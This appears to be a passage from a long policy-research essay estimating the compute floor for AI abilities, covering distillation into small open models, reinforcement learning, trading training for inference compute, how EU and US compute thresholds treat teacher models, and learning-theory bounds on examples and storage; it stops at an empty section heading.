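According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but it was only 40% smaller than its teacher. Later students were much smaller than the models they imitated. Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, has about 15 billion parameters and learned partly from text that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. Generating the artificial text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers unusually high. Phi-4 beat its teacher on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, scoring 57.5% against 49% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

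In January 2025, DeepSeek trained existing Qwen models on reasoning generated by its own large model, R1. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table comparing small open models with leading ones. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the last column is an early version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
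| Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's own version | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% | 70% | 26 |
| R1 student, 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% | 41 |
| R1 student, 14B | January 2025 | 15 billion | 48% | 74% | 38 |
| R1 student, 8B, from an updated teacher | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% | 42 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | September 2024 | Undisclosed | 60% | 74% | 43 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Undisclosed | 75% | 84% | 52 |

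Four months after OpenAI released o1-mini, the 32B student roughly matched it but remained well behind o1. By May, a student a quarter of the size did as well as the 32B one. The smaller student had a better teacher and started from a newer Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Small models in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low effort. Both small models fit on one H100, and compressed versions run on a MacBook.

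Alibaba's next small model came closer to the other models of its time. The Next Web's *Alibaba’s new small model runs on a laptop* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scored 52. This matched GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI had promoted as the most cost-efficient model in its latest series, and was close to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. On a separate index of agent tasks, Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. The small model was still some way from the top overall, since Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58 and ranked only fifth.

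Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on the new version. Its successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, was released on 4 December and scores 25, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. No other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters scores as high as Qwen4-35B-A3B. The Spanish news agency Europa Press reported on the day of the release that the new model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token and runs on a single graphics card.

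It is unclear how much of this came from distilling Qwen3.8-Max into the smaller model. Alibaba distilled some of its earlier Qwen3 models, but it has not disclosed the training data or methods for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

A small model can also take a lot of compute to train. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, the 6ND formula gives 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of V4 Pro's figure. The two figures are this close because V4 Pro uses only 48.9 billion of its parameters on each token, while the Qwen model uses all 27 billion. On the same assumption, Qwen4-35B-A3B would have taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a much larger saving, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how many tokens it used.

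Some of the compute has also moved from training to inference. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-27B generated 160 million tokens, almost four times the median for comparable open models.

How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. With data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average lag in 2026 at four months. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the leading open model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

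Zhipu has reached that position with far fewer chips than its American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese company, combined. One would expect a lag of half a year on a small fraction of the budget if followers learn from leaders' models, although published research and hired talent could also help explain it.

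### What small models lack

The clearest weakness of small models is memory for facts, since a model with more parameters can store more of them. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In its April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both the medium and low settings. A larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Reasoning for longer does not close this gap, because a model can't deduce a fact it never stored.

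By August the weakness looked less severe, mainly because the newer model guessed less, though it still couldn't answer most of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model answered 17% of the questions correctly and avoided a wrong answer on 71% of the rest. It therefore got about 24% of all the questions wrong, for a score of about −6. Artificial Analysis revised the test during 2026, so the comparison with −42 is loose.

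A student model's missing facts may not be much of an obstacle to someone who wants to misuse it. With a search tool, the model can look up anything public, and Epoch AI points out that tools considerably improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 with no extra training. Missing facts should matter more when they are hard to find or nobody has written them down.

It is harder to tell how well small models handle unfamiliar tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, but 5.6% on version 4.1. It scored 90.5% on GPQA Diamond but 0.5% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks. Test designers make new versions hard for every model, so these drops aren't clear evidence that the model had learned the style of the old tests.

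Comparing models on the same new tests is fairer. In the results 凤凰网 describes, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, while using a ninth as many parameters per token. It was only three points behind GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's economy model, on the revised index. Small models therefore do not seem to have fallen far behind Luna on recent tests, though Luna may have similar weaknesses.

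### When distillation saves compute

The comparisons above set a student against a larger model. To find out whether distillation saves compute, one has to compare the student with a model of the same size that learned from ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, did this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of C4. They fitted a formula for the student's loss that can be written, in simplified form, as

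student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The bracket shrinks as either grows, much as in the ordinary scaling law. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Beyond some point the increase outweighs the decrease and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students.

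When a teacher model already exists and training compute is modest, a distilled student does better than a model of the same size trained on ordinary text. With enough compute the advantage disappears, because both methods approach the lowest loss that a model of that size can reach. Larger students need more compute before this happens.

The answer changes once the budget has to pay for the teacher:

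| What the compute budget pays for | Better method |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Distillation, up to a limit that rises with student size |
| Training the student and running the teacher | Distillation, up to a similar kind of limit |
| Training both models, with the teacher's predictions stored for reuse | Ordinary training |
| Training both models and running the teacher for one student | Ordinary training |

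In the last two cases, ordinary training outperforms distillation at all but the largest compute budgets, where the two perform equally well. Busbridge and colleagues point out that the opposite result would be strange, since it would mean that learning through a second model was more efficient than learning from the data directly.

The savings in the favourable cases are moderate. In the paper's examples, distillation takes about three quarters of the compute for a student of 500 million parameters and half for one of 10 billion. The paper says these figures include training the teacher, but that contradicts its main result, so they probably apply when the teacher already exists. DistilBERT's 3% looks far more impressive because it compares the student with BERT, but that comparison doesn't show what a model of DistilBERT's size could have learned from ordinary text.

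These experiments measure loss on web text. Most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics, so we can infer little from the formula about distilling reasoning. For reasoning, the Qwen3 figures suggest that distillation takes a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning does, but these figures, too, leave out the teacher's compute.

The from-scratch floor is a total that includes the teacher's compute, and nothing here suggests that distillation reduces it. Nobody can distil an ability until some model has it. The follower's floor counts only the further compute needed once a capable model is available, even if only through a paid service. For a small copy, that may be thousands of times less than the compute used to make the original. When a developer releases the weights, followers can also learn from the model's full output probabilities.

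Small models can keep improving as the large models they are distilled from improve, even if no one discovers a better way to train from scratch. Steven Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Published estimates of training compute can hide this dependence on larger models. Epoch AI's figures exclude synthetic data generation, so a progress estimate based on them omits the compute a teacher model used to produce training text.

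### Counting the teacher

A law that counts training compute has to specify whose compute it means. Consider an invented teacher that uses 200 billion parameters on each token and learned from 100 trillion tokens. It writes 20 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token. Writing takes 2, because the model only runs forwards. (Giving probabilities for existing text would cost the same.)

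| What the law counts | Added compute | Total | Legal thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| Also writing the text | 2 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's |
| Also training the teacher | 6 × 200 billion × 100 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The EU's and the American states' |

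The same student can thus fall below every threshold in force or above all of them. The rules differ mainly on the second row:

| Rule | Training the student | Writing the text | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| EU AI Act | Counted | Counted | Not among the Act's examples |
| California SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

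Epoch AI notes that policies also tend not to count the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, or for models that filter training data.

The EU's broader count makes a difference only when the teacher generates a very large amount of text. Suppose the developer instead downloads a finished 30-billion-parameter model and trains it on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's reasoning. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and generating the text takes 4 × 10²¹, for a total of about 6 × 10²¹. If the downloaded model took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, training the student used a two-thousandth of that, far below the one third at which the EU would normally treat the developer as a new provider.

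Adding the teacher's training compute would catch both students, but it raises other problems. A large laboratory may distil one teacher into many students. If the law counted all of the teacher's compute towards each student, even a tiny translation model could count as a frontier model. If it divided that compute among the students, a developer could reduce each one's share by making more of them. A developer who trains a student on text bought from a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has or how long it was trained, and so couldn't calculate the total.

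The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act covered a student of a covered model if the student's own compute, not counting the teacher's, cost more than $5 million. At Magic's price of roughly $3 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, training the first student above would cost about $11 million, so the act would have applied. The second student's extra training would cost less than $20,000, so the act probably would not have applied. Enforcing such a rule depends on finding out which model generated the training text, and a developer who wanted to stay outside the law would have good reason not to keep a record.

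## Abilities added by reinforcement learning and by longer reasoning

With reinforcement learning, a model can improve from its own attempts, whereas distillation requires a better model to copy. Longer reasoning improves a model's answers without further training. Both can make a model much more capable without increasing its pretraining compute.

In December 2026, Kaplan published the pretraining losses of several generations of models together with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, an in-house version of Epoch AI's index. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

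| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses are comparable only within a company. GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be able to do, but not the most.

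GPT-4.5 also gives a rough idea of what more pretraining would have achieved. It took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Yet it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o, while o1 gained more than that without any improvement in loss. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's other methods changed too. Also, o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so their scores reflect extra inference compute as well as extra training.

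### Learning from answers a computer can check

The training behind o1 and its successors relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers use it for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics or code. A computer can check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the program.

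In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates each attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Without needing an example solution, training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

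Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for the amount the model learns. For a model with N parameters, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, or 8N in total, compared with 6N in pretraining. The model also gets only one grade, right or wrong, for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining corrects its prediction of every token.

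### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. It may only make the model more reliable at finding answers that it already found occasionally after pretraining.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition. A single attempt succeeded 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 19% afterwards. But with 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 30% of them. Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the base model, substituting the trained model's preferred next token only where the two models differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

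So the base model already had much of the ability needed to solve the problems. But reinforcement learning did more than make it reliable, since the trained model solved 40% of the problems when it also had 16 attempts. The trained model's answers were twice as long, so some of the improvement came from using more inference compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could control everything a model had seen. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never produced, though it also reinforced some wrong moves.

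*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by perfecting simple steps the model can already do. On a task with many steps, fewer errors at each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success. Whether that counts as a new ability or an old one made reliable matters little to someone who only wants the problem solved.

Pretraining still matters a great deal. In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained for longer also improved faster. A weak model learns slowly from reinforcement learning because when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

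Training on a few solutions from a stronger model can get a model past this point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of mathematics problems that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could solve within 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not increase that share. They then picked about 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' share. Someone with access to a stronger model can therefore get further with reinforcement learning than someone without it, which is another way the follower's floor can lie below the from-scratch floor.

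### What reasoning training is worth in compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about ten. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

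Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from the effect of the thinking. The two contributed about equally. For a tenfold gain, that means roughly threefold from each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. They rest on few models and on guesses about which reasoning model came from which base model. The gain also depends on the task. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did only slightly better at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

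Overall AI progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents helping with its research.

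### How much training compute goes into it

Until researchers developed new reasoning methods around September 2024, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model pretrained for $20 million and post-trained for the same $2 million would perform equally well. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI could make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

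The share has risen since then. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Each further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year.

The leading companies seldom disclose how much of their training compute now goes to reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Those runs were tiny, so they are better evidence that the best share rises with budget than of what share a large laboratory should choose. The share also depends on which computation is counted. *Thomson* (2026), which reports training compute by the EU's method,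 includes 32 extra chips that ran throughout each reinforcement-learning stage only to grade answers.

Even a modest amount of compute is enough to give an existing model a lot of practice. MIRI's draft treaty allows 10²³ FLOP of further training. At 8N operations per token, that would cover about 26 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each by DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1,500 attempts at each problem in a set of 17,000, which is about the size of the set Zhang and colleagues used.

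### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

After training ends, a user can still get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, giving it several attempts, or dividing the task among many agents. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it in one calculation. It finds that anyone who plans to use many attempts should train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because each attempt then takes less compute.

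Magic's two largest models give a rough example of the exchange. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model pretrained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP solved 31% of Magic's competition problems, and the one pretrained with 1.63 × 10²⁴ solved 72%. If a perfect checker picked out any right answer, how many attempts at each problem would the smaller model need to match the larger model's 72%?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

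1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p were 0.31 on every problem, four attempts would be enough, because they would solve 77% of the problems. But some problems are much harder than others, and extra attempts at those mostly fail. The Qwen model, with its 10% success rate, solved 30% of the AIME problems in 16 attempts, but would have solved 81% if all had been equally hard.

Roberts and colleagues allow for this by letting p vary between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, a and b. The average of p is a/(a + b), and the expected share of problems solved in k attempts becomes

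1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

The Qwen results fit a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. If a + b is also 1 for Magic's smaller model, then a = 0.31 and b = 0.69, and the model needs 25 attempts to reach 72%. This estimate takes the spread in difficulty from another model and another test, so the true number of attempts could be quite different.

If both models follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, they have about 36 billion and 117 billion parameters. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the smaller model's 25 attempts use 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the larger model's single attempt uses 2.3 × 10¹⁵. The smaller model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more on each problem, but its training took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP less, so it uses less compute in total until it has worked on more than 90 million problems. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore has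 good reason to train the larger model, but someone who wants a single working cyberattack does not.

| Extra inference | Task and model | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 times as many tokens | Science and mathematics tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 3 times more pretraining compute |
| 16 checked attempts | MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, 4-billion-parameter Qwen | Nearly all the gain from reinforcement learning (83% against 84%) |
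| 16 checked attempts | AIME, the same Qwen model | More than the gain from reinforcement learning (30% against 19%) |
| About 25 checked attempts | Magic's competition problems (estimate above) | A training run ten times larger |

All of these are mathematics or exam questions. A rate for teams of agents is harder to give, because the benefit depends on how well they divide the work. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

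### Where the exchange stops

Repeated attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no checker, in which the base model repeatedly revises its answer towards text to which it assigns a higher probability. This raised scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly concludes from a simplified mathematical model that extra compute helps more in inference than in training if the judge is good and the task easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

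The exchange also gets worse as the chance of success on each attempt falls. The table shows how many attempts Magic's smaller model would need, under the same assumptions, for an even chance of solving one problem. The last column gives the time those attempts would take on a single A100 at top speed.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Inference compute | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
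| 10% | 7 | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 16 seconds |
| 1% | 69 | 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 minutes |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 hours |
| 0.0001% | 693,147 | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 19 days |

Even if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the compute is affordable, and the time needed to check the attempts is likely to matter much more. If a person needs a minute to judge each attempt, checking 693,147 of them takes 16 months without a break. If each check takes a week of laboratory work, checking even 69 attempts takes more than a year.

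Inference can therefore probably replace training more easily in hacking than in work on pathogens. An attacker can run a candidate exploit on a private copy of the software and see at once whether it works. Trial and error is riskier on a live network, where each failure may alert the defenders.

### From a single number to a curve

Roberts and colleagues also extended the ordinary scaling law to include the number of attempts k:

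L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

L is now the loss on the task, defined as the average negative logarithm of the chance of success within k attempts. The constants differ from those for text, and a and b are exponents here. A developer who wants a particular L can train less and compensate with a larger k. But even infinitely many attempts remove only the last term, so by this formula a model that is too small or has seen too little data never reaches the target. Reaching it would require some minimum of training compute, however much inference the developer used.

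Under the beta formula, by contrast, enough attempts will solve any problem as long as p is above zero, so there is no minimum. Roberts and colleagues fitted both formulas to models with fewer than a billion parameters and got similar forecasts, but their experiments can't show what happens after a billion attempts.

Taken literally, the beta formula must be right in the limit of unlimited attempts if the checker is perfect, because an untrained model picks tokens more or less at random and would eventually write any given answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, a specific 100-token answer would take around 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. The absolute floor in training FLOP alone is therefore zero, but only for someone with an impossible amount of inference compute.

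A useful floor has to include an inference budget. In the Magic example, solving 72% of the problems takes either 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training and 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of inference per problem, or 1.6 × 10²³ of training and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ of inference per problem. These are two points on a curve, and better training methods, including reinforcement learning, move the curve down. Cheaper chips let people use more inference and less training to get the same result. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same money will buy ten times as much inference in about six years. Where answers are easy to check, models under a fixed training threshold will therefore become more capable in use even if nobody finds a better way to train them.

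## Lower bounds from learning theory

Training runs can only put an upper limit on the compute an ability needs, so a lower limit has to come from a proof. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a computer can learn from data, contains many proofs that a learner needs some minimum of examples, storage or time. Nearly all of them assume the learner doesn't yet know which of many possible tasks it faces. They put no limit on someone who already has the answer, and none of the proofs gives a FLOP figure that a legislator could use.

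### How many examples a learner needs

The best-known bound comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a program has to learn from labelled examples to tell spam from ordinary email. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it mislabels no more than a fraction ε of future email. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, training must have at least a 99% chance of producing a program that labels at least 95% of future email correctly.

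The number of examples needed depends on the range of rules the program can choose from. Theorists measure this range by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. If every rule gives each of 10,000 words a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a cut-off, d is 10,001.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two results from 1989. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, the number of examples m must satisfy

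m ≥ max{(d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ)}

This lower bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. For the spam filter, the first term is 6,250 and the second is 88, so no program can guarantee success with fewer than 6,250 messages. Hanneke devised a learning algorithm that needs only a constant multiple of the minimum number of examples.

A mailbox designed to make learning difficult shows where the first term comes from. One message containing none of the 10,000 words makes up 60% of the mail. The other 40% consists of 10,000 rare messages, each containing a different one of the words, and any of them may be spam. About 2,500 of the 6,250 messages the program learns from will be rare ones, so it will have seen at most a quarter of the rare messages. It can only guess at the others, which make up 30% of the mail, and it gets half of them wrong. Its error rate is then about 15%, three times the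 limit.

Real email is easier because words occur together, so a program that learns about one suspicious word also learns something about others. The theorem covers the worst case. A PAC learner must succeed for every rule in its range and every possible mixture of messages, whereas a spam filter only has to work on the mail that people send. The theorem also doesn't give a good estimate for a particular network. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, finds that the number of examples that guarantees learning is about a million times the number below which learning is impossible.

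Prior knowledge further reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Mathematics models improved after Cai and colleagues trained them on about 20 worked solutions, presumably because the models had already learned most of what they needed during pretraining. In the extreme case, Hanneke notes, a learner with only one rule to consider needs no examples.

The bound also applies to the number of examples, not to FLOP. A learner must spend at least one operation on each example it reads, so a proof that some ability takes a trillion examples would establish a minimum of only 10¹² FLOP, one ten-trillionth of the EU's threshold. The usual formula's 6N operations per token describes how people train transformers and isn't a proven minimum.

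### How much a model can store

Storage bounds come closer to real language models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random. Because the details were random, they knew how much information the biographies contained, about 47.6 bits per person apart from the name. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the text and used each model's loss to calculate how much of this information it had stored.

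Models that saw every fact 1,000 times in training could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, they could store about 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit figure hardly changed with the model's depth or width, and the models could learn to use the facts to answer questions instead of only reciting the text.

These measurements rest on a simple theorem. Suppose there are N facts, each with T equally likely values. A model that can learn any of the Tᴺ possible sets of facts perfectly needs different weights for each set, so its weights must contain at least N log₂ T bits. A model with 8-bit parameters therefore can't store more than 8 bits of facts per parameter, however it is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their models' trained parameters to 8 bits lost almost none of the stored knowledge, so the models reached about a quarter of this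 limit.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models trained on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, which suggests that training uses few of the extra bits. Morris and colleagues counted any saving in the space needed to store the training data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about named people.

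Both figures can vary between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated Morris and colleagues' experiment with another family of transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. According to the paper, such results measure how much the models did store and do not set an upper limit for the architecture. Still, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall.

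To convert these figures into FLOP, suppose an ability requires 10¹⁰ bits of facts, somewhat less than the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li allow for English Wikipedia and English textbooks together. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 5 × 10⁹ parameters to store them. If stating the facts takes 10⁹ tokens and the model sees each fact 1,000 times, it trains on 10¹² tokens, and 6ND gives 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is slightly above the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin to monitor training runs.

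Small changes to the method move the result below that point:

| Method | Parameters used per token | Tokens read | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1,000 exposures | 5 × 10⁹ | 10¹² | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Ordinary model, 100 exposures at 1 bit per parameter | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Mixture of 32 experts, 1,000 exposures | 5.7 × 10⁸ | 10¹² | 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The last row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model with 32 experts stores only 1.3 times less information per parameter while using 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Junk in the training data can raise the estimate. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful information at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker before each useful passage limited the reduction in storage to a factor of two.

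A developer can even skip the training and calculate the weights of a fact-storing layer directly from a list of facts, using a procedure in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025). Training both halves of the layer instead gave it about eight times the capacity, but the size of a calculated layer grows with the number of facts in the same way as a trained layer's. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) improves on such constructions and shows that the resulting layers work inside a transformer, though so far only a single-layer one. A model with a search tool could also look the facts up in an ordinary database, which would hold the same 10¹⁰ bits in 1.25 gigabytes.

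So 3 × 10²² FLOP is an estimate for one way of teaching facts to a model. Only the number of bits is proven, and the proof holds only when the facts are random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that nobody can prove a storage bound for one fixed set of facts, because a designer could build those facts into the program and leave nothing to learn.

Many abilities also need far less storage than a list of all their results would. A table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries, but a few lines of code can add any two of them. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that once the real text used for training exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and generalised more. No one knows how many bits a hacker's or a biologist's knowledge would take up after allowing for all such patterns.

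### How many steps learning takes

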